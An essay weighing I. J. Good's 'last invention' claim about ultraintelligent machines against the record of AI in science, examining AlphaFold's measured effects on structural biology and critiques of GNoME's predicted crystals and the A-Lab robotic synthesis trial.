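# What the record of AI in science so far says about the "last invention" claim

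## The last-invention claim and how each side reads the evidence

The last-invention claim comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that the first machine far cleverer than any human would be the last invention people ever need to make, because the machine could do the rest of the inventing. The claim began as a thought experiment, and some of the world's richest companies now treat something close to it as a goal.

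Supporters and sceptics both argue from what artificial intelligence (AI) has already done in science. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. GNoME, from the same company, proposes new crystals. Drugs that AI helped to design have reached clinical trials, and AI has produced new results in mathematics. None of these systems is the machine Good had in mind, so their results cannot settle his conclusion, but they are relevant to the steps in his argument.

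### Good's argument

Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

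The filmmaker James Barrat observed in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote the passage usually stop just before the condition. Without the condition the conclusion fails, because a machine that nobody controls might keep inventing things, but not for us. Good's *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) gives an earlier version of the argument, in which people hand all the problems of science and technology to machines, and the result is either utopia or human extermination.

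Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but that does not refute his argument, which is about what would follow if the machine existed.

Good's argument has a gap. His definition covers intellectual activities, but his conclusion is about invention, and producing a working invention also takes laboratories, factories and often a long wait for results. The conclusion follows only if a machine that does all the thinking can also do the rest, direct it, or find a way around it. Much of the present dispute is about whether it can.

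### Three claims in one

People who cite Good often combine three claims, though some could be true without the others. The first is that AI can do the intellectual work of invention. The second is that once AI does that work, invention as a whole speeds up greatly. The third, and boldest, is that invention no longer needs any human contribution.

AI could have the ability to invent without speeding up research much, if thinking was never what held projects up. Research could also speed up tenfold and still require people at a few points. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan similarly warns that delegating tasks to AI, automating a whole process, making faster progress and setting off an intelligence explosion are different things. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but by his account they ship products only moderately faster, and the benefit to users remains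 unclear. He considers this a sensible default expectation for other fields, but grants that one precedent doesn't guarantee the same result elsewhere.

Nobody has built the ultraintelligent machine Good was writing about, so a disappointing project might show only that its AI was not clever enough. Whether it counts against Good's claim depends on why the project stayed slow. A better AI would propose better candidates if poor ones were the problem, but more intelligence might not have shortened a two-year wait to see whether patients recovered.

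### The supporters' case

Demis Hassabis pitched DeepMind to investors in 2010 with a two-step plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published, he explained that the first step meant building artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that "everything else" meant the big questions of science and medicine. He defines AGI elsewhere as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind, and he expects it in 2030, give or take a year. He also hopes that Isomorphic Labs, a drug company he co-founded, will cut drug discovery from years to months, and perhaps one day to weeks.

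His colleague Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's scientific work, gives a reason to expect such gains to spread. In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, Kohli (2026) describes a strategy of attacking "root node" problems, which are bottlenecks that hold up whole branches of later research. A bottleneck is a slow step that limits the pace of research however fast the other steps become. His team prefers problems that scientists broadly agree will not yield to traditional methods within a decade. On this account, letting every later project that depended on the step start further along is a larger gain than the time AI saves on the step itself.

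How far DeepMind's successes generalise depends on how it chose its problems. In Hassabis and Manyika's *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), an interview, Hassabis says he looks for problems with an enormous space of possible answers, enough data or a good enough simulator to learn the shape of that space, and a clear measure of success. Protein structure met all three criteria, but only after biologists had spent decades working out about 150,000 structures in the laboratory. Many research questions have no comparable archive of data and no agreed measure of success.

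The philosophers Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make the broadest argument for a change of pace. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they say advanced AI will more likely than not bring "a century in a decade", meaning ten years with all the technological progress one would expect by 2125 at the last century's rate. They base this on growth in research effort. Human effort grows by about 4% a year, while the effort that AI systems can supply grows about 25-fold a year on the trends they describe, so total effort should rise sharply once AI matches human researchers.

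MacAskill and Moorhouse do not assume that a thousand times the effort brings a thousand times the progress, because ideas get harder to find as a field matures and researchers working in parallel add less and less. History supports this. In *The Eternal Complement*, an essay published on a platform that OpenAI runs, Asirvatham and Mokski (2026) cite an estimate by the economist Nick Bloom and colleagues that keeping up Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Allowing for these effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that making a century's worth of progress in a decade requires total research effort to grow at least 600-fold over the ten years. In their conservative scenario, it grows ten-million-fold.

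They also concede that progress would speed up most where researchers can reason from first principles or simulate, as in mathematics and computer science, and less where they need slow or expensive experiments. This matters a good deal for the record so far, and drug development is one of their two examples of the slower kind. The concession doesn't contradict their forecast, which concerns progress overall. Even if medicine stood still, they argue, other fields could supply the century of progress.

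These supporters make a case about AI's ability and pace, but none of them defends the whole last-invention claim. Hassabis expects hypotheses to come from human experts for the next decade or so, with AI making those experts perhaps ten or a hundred times more efficient. This is hard to reconcile with AGI by 2030, since a system with every human cognitive ability could form hypotheses too. Kohli says AI will not replace scientists. He reports that AI agents tend to find solutions that break assumptions the scientists held but forgot to state, so people have to specify problems with great care. MacAskill and Moorhouse think people cannot leave every decision to future AI.

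Hassabis and Kohli are also describing their own company's work, though they and their colleagues recognize its limits. James Manyika, a senior Google executive, acknowledges overstatement, false claims and computed breakthroughs that do not match reality in his *Introductory Notes* (2026) to a collection on AI and science. At Stanford, Hassabis complained that there are too few clear benefits to point to. He said there should be twenty AlphaFolds and that the industry should cure cancer rather than talk about curing it.

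### The sceptics' case

Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at Oxford, argued against the last-invention claim in a March 2026 column carried by the Taipei Times. He grants, for the sake of argument, that future systems will learn, experiment and produce new solutions far beyond today's, but he still objects to the claim.

In his view, discovery is a chain only as strong as its weakest link. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986 because a small rubber seal failed in the cold, although its engines were sound. An AGI might likewise finish early medical research quickly and still help no one if it could not get a drug through clinical trials, manufacture it at scale and win approval. Automating the early stages would move human work to the remaining bottlenecks.

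Frey's next objection concerns know-how that nobody has written down. Delegations from Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union visited Henry Ford's factories to learn the routines, tooling and daily shop-floor problem-solving that no blueprint recorded. Toyota's methods were hard to copy for similar reasons. Frey doubts that workers would share what they know if cameras and microphones recorded them for AI to learn from, thinks European privacy law would forbid much of this recording, and adds that some know-how may be impossible to record. Only the last doubt is about what a machine could learn, and Ford's visitors did go to his factories to learn by watching. The other doubts are about what people would permit, which may vary from country to country.

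He then argues that to make people unnecessary, AGI would have to outperform people who are themselves using AGI. As long as humans and machines have different blind spots, the two together should beat either alone. He cites the board game Go as evidence. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, but in 2023 researchers showed that an amateur with modest computing skills could reliably defeat the best programs by steering them into unusual positions. This is a good reason not to infer superhuman ability everywhere from a superhuman score. It is a weaker argument against Good, because a machine that an amateur could outwit would not meet Good's definition.

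### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

The weak-link argument can be put in numbers. Suppose a project takes one unit of time from start to finish, its steps follow one another, and AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times faster. The rest still takes 1 − *s*. The accelerated share now takes *s*/*k*. The whole project therefore becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. Two illustrative cases, with invented numbers, show how much turns on *s*:

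| Share of the work that AI speeds up (*s*) | How many times faster that share becomes (*k*) | New length of the project | Speed-up of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.8 + 0.02 = 0.82 | about 1.2 times |
| 0.9 | 100 | 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109 | about 9 times |

Raising *k* further gains little. Even if AI did its share instantly, the projects would run 1.25 and 10 times as fast, because the work AI doesn't do limits the speed-up to 1/(1 − *s*). Fitting a century of progress into a decade requires a tenfold speed-up. For any single line of research to go that fast, AI would have to eliminate nine-tenths of the time it now takes.

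The model that MacAskill and Moorhouse use has no such ceiling, so extra research effort always produces some extra progress. They accept that experiments and equipment would slow progress, so they raise the growth in AI effort they think necessary from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. But that allowance is an assumption, and it helps only if more thinking can make up for slow experiments, which it can't do where a slow step imposes a true ceiling.

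Their better reply is that the slow steps could be sped up or avoided. Simulations could replace some experiments. AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human research on choosing the most informative experiments and analysing the data. Laboratories could run many experiments at once, first with more people and later with robots. Hassabis similarly hopes that biologists will be able to explore ideas on a simulated cell, orders of magnitude faster than at the bench, and use the laboratory to validate what they find.

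How much this helps will vary. Running experiments in parallel speeds up independent tests, but not a series in which each test depends on the last, or a trial that has to follow patients for years. A simulation saves time only if it is accurate enough to trust, and checking that takes experiments. Asirvatham and Mokski leave the question open. In one of their futures, reasoning and simulation let a civilisation learn more from fewer experiments. In the other, learning how nature works still requires physical trials, and ideas pile up faster than laboratories and factories can handle them.

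The formula also omits the success rate, because it measures only how long one project takes. To use invented numbers again, if a hundred ten-year drug programmes would normally produce ten usable drugs, and better candidates from AI raise that to twenty, the world gets twice as many drugs although no programme finishes sooner. Cheaper projects would have a similar effect, since the same money would pay for more of them. So a fixed project time does not show that AI has failed to speed up invention overall.

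A higher success rate does not shorten each project, so the first of the extra drugs still arrives after ten years. When one discovery has to wait for another, the delays add up no matter how many projects run in parallel. Good's intelligence explosion is a chain of this kind, in which each machine designs the next.

### Where the sides part

Existing work can help to resolve three remaining disagreements. The first is whether solving one hard step speeds up the steps that follow. Kohli's strategy depends on this, and AlphaFold is the natural test because it made protein structures plentiful when they had been scarce. The second is whether proposing candidates counts as invention, or whether invention begins only when someone has made the thing and shown that it works. GNoME's crystals are the clearest example of this question. The third is whether slow physical steps limit the pace of the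 whole process, which can be examined by comparing drug trials, which have to wait for the human body to respond, with mathematics, which involves almost no such waiting.

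## AlphaFold: what happened after protein structures became easy to predict

AlphaFold2, the version of DeepMind's program that made protein structures plentiful, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. These small molecules, of 20 standard kinds, form a chain that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the sequence cheaply from DNA, but finding the shape by experiment is much harder. Laboratories usually grow a crystal of the protein and fire X-rays at it, or freeze many copies and image them with an electron microscope. One structure takes months to years and can cost $100,000 or more, according to the economists Hill and Stein (2026) in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*. Decades of this work have covered less than 0.1% of known proteins.

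AlphaFold2 predicts a protein's structure mostly from evolutionary evidence. It compares the protein's sequence with related sequences from many species. Two positions that tend to mutate together are probably close to each other in the folded chain. The program combines this evidence with patterns it learned from experimental structures, and it gives each part of its prediction a confidence score from 0 to 100.

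Since 1994, biologists have held a contest in which organisers compare predicted protein structures with experimental ones that are not yet public. Biologists had long treated an accuracy score of 90 out of 100 as equivalent to an experiment. Winning teams rarely averaged above 40 before 2018, when the first AlphaFold reached nearly 60. AlphaFold2 scored nearly 90 in 2020.

In July 2021 DeepMind put 365,000 predicted structures online for free, including those of almost all human proteins, and a year later it had posted more than 200 million. The release makes a good natural experiment, an event that sorts cases into groups much as a trial would. It was sudden and unexpected, and biologists learned a great deal from it about proteins that had no experimental structure but very little about those that already had one.

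### The supporters' numbers

*AlphaFold* (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025), a five-year retrospective on DeepMind's website, reports that the program has more than 3 million users in over 190 countries. Hassabis and John Jumper, who leads the protein team, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. Jumper told Fortune (2025) that using the program is now "just a part of training to be a molecular biologist". The retrospective also estimates that determining 200 million structures by experiment would have taken hundreds of millions of years. That comparison somewhat overstates the program's benefit, since nobody would have paid to solve all those proteins one at a time.

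DeepMind cites a study from the Innovation Growth Lab, which evaluates innovation policy, as evidence that output changed. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, compared researchers who had cited the AlphaFold2 papers with other structural biologists. Researchers who built on AlphaFold2 submitted experimental structures at a rate 45–49% higher. Hassabis and colleagues combine two findings when they describe this as a rise of over 40% in *novel* structures. The percentage covers all experimental structures, and the study found separately that users' structures tended to be less like known ones.

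The same study found much smaller gains elsewhere. Users published only 2.5% more papers. Papers linked to AlphaFold2 were about twice as likely as ordinary structural biology papers to be cited in clinical articles, a result that DeepMind quotes, but the researchers and laboratories themselves showed no significant increase. Google DeepMind supported the study, as Innovation Growth Lab acknowledges on its *AI in Science* web page, where the lab also says it kept full control of the method, analysis and report.

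### Laboratories kept solving structures

Hill and Stein found that the rate at which laboratories deposited experimental protein structures hardly changed after July 2021, and may have risen slightly. If predictions were as good as experiments, laboratories might be expected to stop doing the experiments. The data came from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive where researchers must deposit experimental structures to publish. Hill and Stein counted some 61,600 deposits between 2017 and early 2024, after removing near-duplicates and Covid-19 proteins.

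More than 60% of the deposits near the end of the period relied on data collected after the release, so scientists were not just finishing old projects. *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science* kept publishing such work at a similar rate. Researchers as a whole also did not shift to proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly, since AlphaFold's average confidence score for the proteins they chose fell by only about one point.

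Researchers did change how they worked. X-ray measurements capture only part of the information needed to reconstruct a protein's shape, so researchers usually start from the known structure of a similar protein and adjust it to fit their data. As a rule of thumb, the two proteins need to share at least 30% of their sequence. Before 2021, scientists studying a protein with no such relative often had to use a slower method. Now they can start from a predicted structure.

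By the end of Hill and Stein's data, researchers were using AlphaFold predictions for over half of the proteins that had no similar known structure and about 10% of those that had one. These shares count only X-ray structures that scientists solved from a starting model they named.

This made one awkward step easier, but the total barely changed. The other steps probably explain much of this. Before a prediction can help interpret measurements, a team has to produce the protein, purify it and often crystallise it. Mohnen and Gans (2026) note in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* that a large American programme built for high volume deposited structures for fewer than 3% of its chosen proteins.

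### A 45% gain and a flat total

The Innovation Growth Lab's figure and Hill and Stein's flat line can both be right. For example, 100 laboratories might each solve ten structures a year. Half of them adopt AlphaFold and rise to twelve, while the rest lose staff, grants or instrument time to the adopters and fall to eight. Users then solve 50% more structures than non-users, but the total is still 1,000.

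Users may also differ from non-users for reasons unrelated to the software. A laboratory that has just won a large grant might both adopt new tools and solve more structures. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their earlier records, which removes the crudest form of this problem, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out hidden differences in resources or priorities. Their measure of use is also loose. They treat a citation as a sign of continuing influence, but someone can cite AlphaFold2 once and seldom use it.

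A real gain might also be too small to notice in a total that varies from quarter to quarter. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) found in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* that 20.5% of the structures deposited in 2024 came from papers citing AlphaFold2. If AlphaFold2 had raised output by 45% for those structures alone, the total would be only about 7% higher than without it.

The 45% figure is decent evidence that AlphaFold2 fits well into experimental work, but poor evidence that the field as a whole now solves structures 45% faster. Hill and Stein's count rules out a speedup that large.

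### Why predictions have not replaced experiments

AlphaFold's predictions can be wrong even where it assigns them very high confidence. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger et al., 2024) checked predictions directly against X-ray data, and many matched remarkably closely. But in a comparison of around 100 structures, about 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold had placed with very high confidence were in meaningfully the wrong position. Even a small error can matter a lot to a chemist fitting a drug into a pocket on a protein's surface, though it may not matter to someone who only needs the protein's rough shape.

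A more basic difficulty is that many proteins have more than one shape. They flex, and they change shape when they bind to a drug, a metal ion, DNA or another protein, or when the acidity around them changes. AlphaFold2 typically predicts a single default shape, whereas an experimenter can observe the protein under chosen conditions. *Toward Experiment-Guided AlphaFold* (2026), from the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, describes a method for guiding AlphaFold with experimental data. This improves its predictions but still requires experiments.

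Hill and Stein offer a less flattering explanation too. Structural biologists have spent years learning these methods, many have tenure, and they may prefer to carry on. The continued interest of top journals is some evidence against this, though referees may share the same tastes. A later version of the paper includes a survey, quoted in the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project's *What Was AlphaFold?*, in which only 6% of structural biologists said they trusted predictions enough to skip experimental checks always or most of the time, and 29% said they never did. The respondents had an interest in the matter, but they are also best placed to know where the predictions fail.

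### New proteins or familiar ones

AlphaFold2 may have changed what scientists study more than how much they produce. Sun and colleagues counted an experimental structure as novel if nobody had already deposited one for a protein with a closely matching sequence. The share of novel structures had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. The decline stopped after AlphaFold2's release in 2021, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points above the earlier trend.

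The change appeared mainly among proteins whose structures AlphaFold predicts with confidence, and in papers that cite AlphaFold. Papers that did not cite it showed no comparable shift. This fits the idea that a good prediction makes an unfamiliar protein less risky to study. However, the difference between the two groups of papers is weaker evidence than it looks, because scientists working on unfamiliar proteins have more reason to use AlphaFold. They would cite it more often even if it had not affected which proteins they chose to study.

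Mohnen and Gans reach a nearly opposite conclusion from the same archive. They compared proteins by how much of each one AlphaFold predicts confidently. Deposits rose by 41% for fully covered proteins, but the growth came from further work on proteins that already had an experimental structure. Deposits of first structures did not increase, and the proteins solved for the first time tended to be close relatives of ones already solved.

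The two studies disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Sun and colleagues compare the whole field with its past, which assumes that the earlier decline would otherwise have continued in a straight line. Mohnen and Gans compare well-predicted proteins with poorly predicted ones, so they would miss an effect that raised interest in all unfamiliar proteins equally. These differences don't resolve the conflict, because Sun and colleagues find the change specifically among confident predictions, where Mohnen and Gans find no increase in first structures. For now, it seems safer to say that AlphaFold changed which experiments people do than that it pushed them toward unfamiliar proteins.

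Which proteins laboratories study also matters for later AI systems, because these systems learn from experimental structures. Mohnen and Gans worry that laboratories will neglect remote proteins, because an individual laboratory gains little from supplying training data, even though the structures of these proteins would do the most to extend the next program's range.

### From structures to biology, and from biology to drugs

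Most people who use protein structures get them from others and want to know what a protein does in a cell or how it contributes to a disease. The biochemist Andrea Pauli, for example, had spent years studying how sperm and egg fuse in zebrafish. Her group knew that Bouncer, a protein on the egg, was essential but did not know how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold gave them the structure of another protein, Tmem81, whose role in reproduction nobody had known. The group guessed that three sperm proteins, including Tmem81, join together to recognise Bouncer, and then confirmed this with experiments.

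To find out whether such cases were typical, Hill and Stein followed about 547,000 proteins from 2017 to 2024 and counted the papers about each, leaving out those that reported structures. About 8% of the proteins in the database they used had an experimental structure before AlphaFold. These served as the comparison group, since a prediction added little to what biologists already knew about them. The researchers then asked whether papers on the other proteins grew faster:

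relative rise = (papers on unsolved proteins after ÷ before) / (papers on solved proteins after ÷ before) − 1.

As a made-up example, if papers on unsolved proteins rose from 100 to 132 while those on solved proteins rose from 1,000 to 1,100, the relative rise for unsolved proteins would be 1.32/1.10 − 1, or 20%. Comparing growth rates makes sense because the average solved protein already had at least nine times as many papers as the average unsolved one.

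Hill and Stein found a relative rise of 16–25% over the years after the release, and of 35–40% by 2024. The two groups had grown at similar rates beforehand. Papers on previously unsolved proteins were also about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold, which makes it less likely that something else in 2021 caused the change. Sun and colleagues also found, using different data, that papers drawing on structural knowledge shifted towards genes with no experimental structure. Both results are about what scientists study. A relative rise can come partly from scientists leaving well-known proteins, so it does not measure how much biology as a whole sped up.

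Hill and Stein then repeated the comparison for an early step in drug development, in which chemists test whether small molecules bind to a protein. They detected no shift towards the previously unsolved proteins.

Only 1% of the proteins had any such test on record, so the estimates behind this null result are too noisy to rule out a moderate increase. Drug companies also do much of this testing without publishing it, and the data stop in 2024. The result casts doubt on a sudden rush towards new drug targets, but it can't show that AlphaFold has done nothing for drug discovery, especially for proteins whose structures were already known, because those are the comparison group.

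Of two possible explanations, Hill and Stein think the more likely is that a structure is not enough to start a drug project, because chemists first need to know what the protein does and whether it matters in a disease. That knowledge comes from experiments in cells and animals. Papers linking the previously unsolved proteins to disease have increased markedly, so the drug work may follow. Hill and Stein doubt the other explanation, that biologists had already solved the structures of the proteins worth targeting. They cite an American government programme's estimate that drugs could target as many as 4,500 proteins, of which approved drugs target only about 15%.

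### Three years and one tool

AlphaFold2 solved a famous intellectual problem and changed what biologists work on. This partly supports Kohli's strategy of attacking problems that block whole branches of research. But the gains measured so far get smaller at each step from structure prediction to drug development. Predicting structures became almost effortless, basic research shifted by tens of per cent, and early drug research shows no clear change.

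Supporters can fairly reply that three years was too short for AlphaFold to yield approved medicines by 2024, since drug development typically takes 10 to 15 years. Even an exceptionally fast case took six years. Scientists published the structure of a key HIV protein in 1989, and the first drug to block it won approval in 1995. That drug came quickly because regulators were hurrying and biologists already knew why the protein mattered.

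The reply is weaker for binding tests, which come near the start of that process, and the wait is getting longer. According to an account by the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project that is openly hostile to AI companies, the later version of Hill and Stein's paper finds no significant shift in medical patents between 2019 and 2025 towards proteins whose structures were previously unsolved. By contrast, discovering a link between a gene and a disease more than doubles patent applications within four to five years.

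Supporters can also say that AlphaFold2 is a single-purpose tool. Its successor, AlphaFold 3, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and potential drugs, which is closer to what a drug designer needs. Ryan Hill said in Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight?* (2026) that structure prediction is "only one piece of a very large puzzle", and that automating any single task would not meaningfully change the rate of drug discovery. The bottleneck arithmetic supports this. An ultraintelligent machine would not stop at one task, so AlphaFold's limited reach is weak evidence of how far such a machine could go. The machine would still have to find out what thousands of obscure proteins do, which biologists now learn mostly by experimenting on living cells and animals.

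## GNoME and A-Lab: from predicted crystals to usable materials

GNoME, which DeepMind announced in November 2023, predicts crystals that in most cases nobody has made, whereas AlphaFold predicts the structures of proteins that already exist in living things. GNoME therefore comes closer to invention, but its mistakes are harder to catch because there is often no real crystal to compare with the prediction.

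Batteries, computer chips and solar panels depend on inorganic crystals. Chemists have usually found new crystals by modifying known ones, with much trial and error.

### How GNoME proposes a crystal

*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes a search for new crystals that runs in rounds. The program takes known crystals and swaps some of their elements for others, which gave more than a billion candidates over the project. It also starts from chemical formulas alone and tries 100 random arrangements of the atoms for each promising formula. A neural network estimates the candidates' energies and discards most of them. The researchers check the best with density functional theory, a standard but much slower quantum-mechanical calculation, and retrain the network on the results before the next round. After six rounds, more than 80% of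 the structures the network picked passed the check, up from under 6%.

The check asks whether a crystal is stable, meaning that it has no tendency to break down into other known compounds:

margin = energy of the crystal − energy of the best mixture of other compounds containing the same atoms.

A negative margin means that the crystal is stable. If a hypothetical crystal has an energy of −2.00 electronvolts per atom and the best mixture has −1.95, the crystal is stable by 50 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom. An unstable crystal can look stable if the researchers don't know about one of its competitors. The calculation also describes a crystal at absolute zero and doesn't show that anyone can make it.

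DeepMind gave two headline numbers because a crystal's stability depends on which other structures it is compared with. Merchant and colleagues found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with those in earlier databases. Only 381,000 remained stable when the new structures were also compared with each other. These raised the number of known stable crystals from 48,000 to 421,000, which Merchant and colleagues called "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity". DeepMind's announcement, *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* by Merchant and Cubuk (2023), equated the 2.2 million with nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge.

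The best evidence that the predictions describe real crystals was that 736 of them matched structures that other laboratories had made independently. GNoME worked from databases as they stood in March 2021, so later experiments were a fair check. But because a list of matches leaves out failures, it shows only that some predictions are right, not what share of the other 380,000 anyone could make.

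### Credible, novel and useful

The materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri proposed a stricter test in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024). They asked whether a predicted compound is credible, meaning that someone could make it, whether it is more than a trivial variation on a known compound, and whether there is some evidence of a use for it. They reported "scant evidence" of compounds that met all three conditions.

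The chemists first read 250 of the 2,047 entries in a public archive called GNoME Explorer, looking for obvious problems. They found many, but these were the first 250 entries rather than a random sample, so they aren't good evidence of how common the problems are. The chemists then drew ten entries at random from the full list of 384,870. They matched each one to a structure already in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, the main archive of structures from experiments, though the known version was usually more symmetrical.

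TbSmSeO₂, one of the Explorer entries, shows how a known structure can look like a new one. GNoME's version puts the metals terbium and samarium in separate, regularly repeating positions. But their ions have the same charge and nearly the same radius (0.92 and 0.96 ten-billionths of a metre), so in a real sample they would almost certainly share the same positions at random, which chemists call disorder. Without the distinction between the two metals, the crystal has the structure of La₂SeO₂, a lanthanum compound known since 1960.

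Heat favours disorder because there are far more ways to mix atoms than to keep them apart. For an even mixture of two elements, the energy advantage of disorder is *kT* ln 2 per shared position, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the absolute temperature. At 1,000 °C this is about 76 meV per position. Only the two metal atoms of the five atoms in TbSmSeO₂ mix, so the advantage is about 30 meV per atom. Keeping the metals apart would have to lower the energy by more than that, which is unlikely because they are so alike. GNoME's calculations leave out this effect because they assume absolute zero, where the advantage is zero.

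Cheetham and Seshadri also found signs of the problem across the whole list. Artificially ordering similar atoms makes a crystal less symmetrical. The four most common symmetry types in GNoME's list cover about a third of its entries, and all four lack a centre of symmetry. In the experimental archive, only one of the 24 most common types lacks a centre of symmetry, and it covers about 1% of structures.

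Other entries are not useful because they contain radioactive elements. Of these, 18,138 contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, which are available only in minute quantities, and another 23,529 contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together they make up about 11% of the list.

### What ten entries can show

The random sample had only ten entries, but all ten had known structure types, which is enough to estimate a minimum share for the whole list. If a share *p* of the list had known structure types, the chance of drawing ten such entries in a row would be *p*¹⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.74. So, with 95% confidence, at least about 74% of the list has a known structure type, assuming the two chemists matched the structures correctly. To match them, the chemists had to judge which elements would mix.

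A new composition in a known structure type is still a new compound. Sodium chloride and magnesium oxide, for example, share a structure type but are very different substances. GNoME's predictions seem to be new mostly in this way. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) compares 5,000 public GNoME entries with experimental compounds recorded since 1980. Only 3.6% of the entries used a set of elements found together in one of those compounds, but 76.8% combined their elements in familiar proportions. DeepMind chose which 5,000 to publish by a rule it has not fully described, so these percentages may not hold for the full list.

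According to 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*, DeepMind answered that it had deliberately put different elements into known structures. It added that scientists had already made hundreds of the predicted materials, and that it stood by all the claims in its paper. Merchant and colleagues also counted 45,500 new structural patterns among their crystals. This count is compatible with the 74% estimate, but it may be too high if the counting software treated artificially ordered versions of known structures as new.

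This makes the critique a strong argument against the claim of "800 years' worth of knowledge" but a weaker one against the method. Cheetham and Seshadri called the work an exciting advance, and the credibility of the overall compositions gave them confidence in the approach. They expected the list to contain some strikingly novel compounds, although they had not found one. They suggested building more chemistry into the program, such as the fact that rare-earth metals are nearly interchangeable.

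### Disorder and duplicates

*Learning Crystallographic Disorder* (Jakob, Walsh and colleagues, 2025), from Johannes Margraf's group, later estimated how common disorder would be across GNoME's predictions. The group trained a program on experimental crystals to predict from a chemical formula whether elements would share positions. It was right about 90% of the time on crystals it had not seen. Of 554,054 GNoME structures that were stable or within 1 meV per atom of stability, the program classed 80–84% as disordered, depending on how cautious the group made it. The equivalent range for predictions in the Materials Project, a large public database, was 39–47%.

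Jakob and colleagues warn that GNoME's formulas differ a lot from those the program was trained on, so the estimate is quite uncertain. Direct evidence is scarce. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) reports a search for known disordered versions of 50,000 GNoME structures, which found them for only 0.73%. This is a lower bound, because the search could find only versions already recorded, and few people have tried GNoME's combinations of elements.

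The best support for the estimate comes from a laboratory test of similar predictions. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026), Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues tried to make 34 compounds from three public databases other than GNoME's. Jakob's program rated 14 of them as more likely than not to be disordered. None of the 14 clearly formed as predicted, and nine formed disordered versions, although X-rays could not rule out the predicted order in three of those nine.

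A disordered crystal can still be valuable, and battery researchers are studying some because the disorder helps performance. But a disordered crystal may not have the properties calculated for the ordered version, and it may already be known.

In December 2025, the chemistry magazine C&EN reported in *Duplicate structures haunt crystallography databases* that Vitaliy Kurlin's group at the University of Liverpool had found 1,224 pairs of exact duplicates in GNoME's list, along with 43 triplets and one set of four. More than 10% of the stable structures might also be near-duplicates of existing crystals, with an atom or two replaced. The magazine said the paper faced calls for retraction.

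The exact duplicates involve fewer than 1% of the entries, so they hardly change the total, but they do suggest poor quality control. Daniel Widdowson, who works with Kurlin, pointed out that swapping elements should shift the atoms at least slightly, so near-duplicates are to be expected but exact ones are hard to justify. The near-duplicates are largely the trivial variations described in earlier complaints, now measured across the whole list.

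### A-Lab and the test of synthesis

To find out whether a predicted crystal can exist, someone has to try making it in a laboratory. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, was built to speed this up. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial with 58 targets from the Materials Project that also looked stable in DeepMind's data. Programs trained on published recipes chose the ingredients and temperatures. Robots mixed the powders, heated them and examined the products with X-rays, and software identified what had formed. If less than half the product was the target, the laboratory tried another recipe.

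Szymanski and colleagues reported that A-Lab made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Only 37% of the 355 recipes worked, so retrying quickly mattered a good deal. Of the 17 compounds A-Lab failed to make, 11 involved reactions that were too slow. The researchers made two of these by regrinding the powders by hand and heating them further, which A-Lab could not do itself.

Leslie Schoop of Princeton, Robert Palgrave of University College London and their colleagues re-examined the X-ray data for these 43 products and concluded that none was new (Leeman, Liu et al., 2024, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*). About two-thirds were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds. Ordered atoms can produce extra peaks in an X-ray pattern, but if the elements are similar, those peaks may be too faint to see, so a pattern that fits the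 predicted compound may fit a known one just as well. They argue that anyone claiming a new compound has to rule out the known ones. They blame much of the trouble on unreliable automated analysis, though they were impressed that robots and AI could run the whole cycle.

The Berkeley team's later *Author Correction* removes one compound mistakenly included in the training data and classes four others as inconclusive, leaving 36 successes out of 40. It also explains that "novel" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The team thus concedes most of the argument about novelty. The argument about identification is less settled because the team, as Di Gianluca and colleagues note, counts partly disordered versions of a target as successes, and its critics do not.

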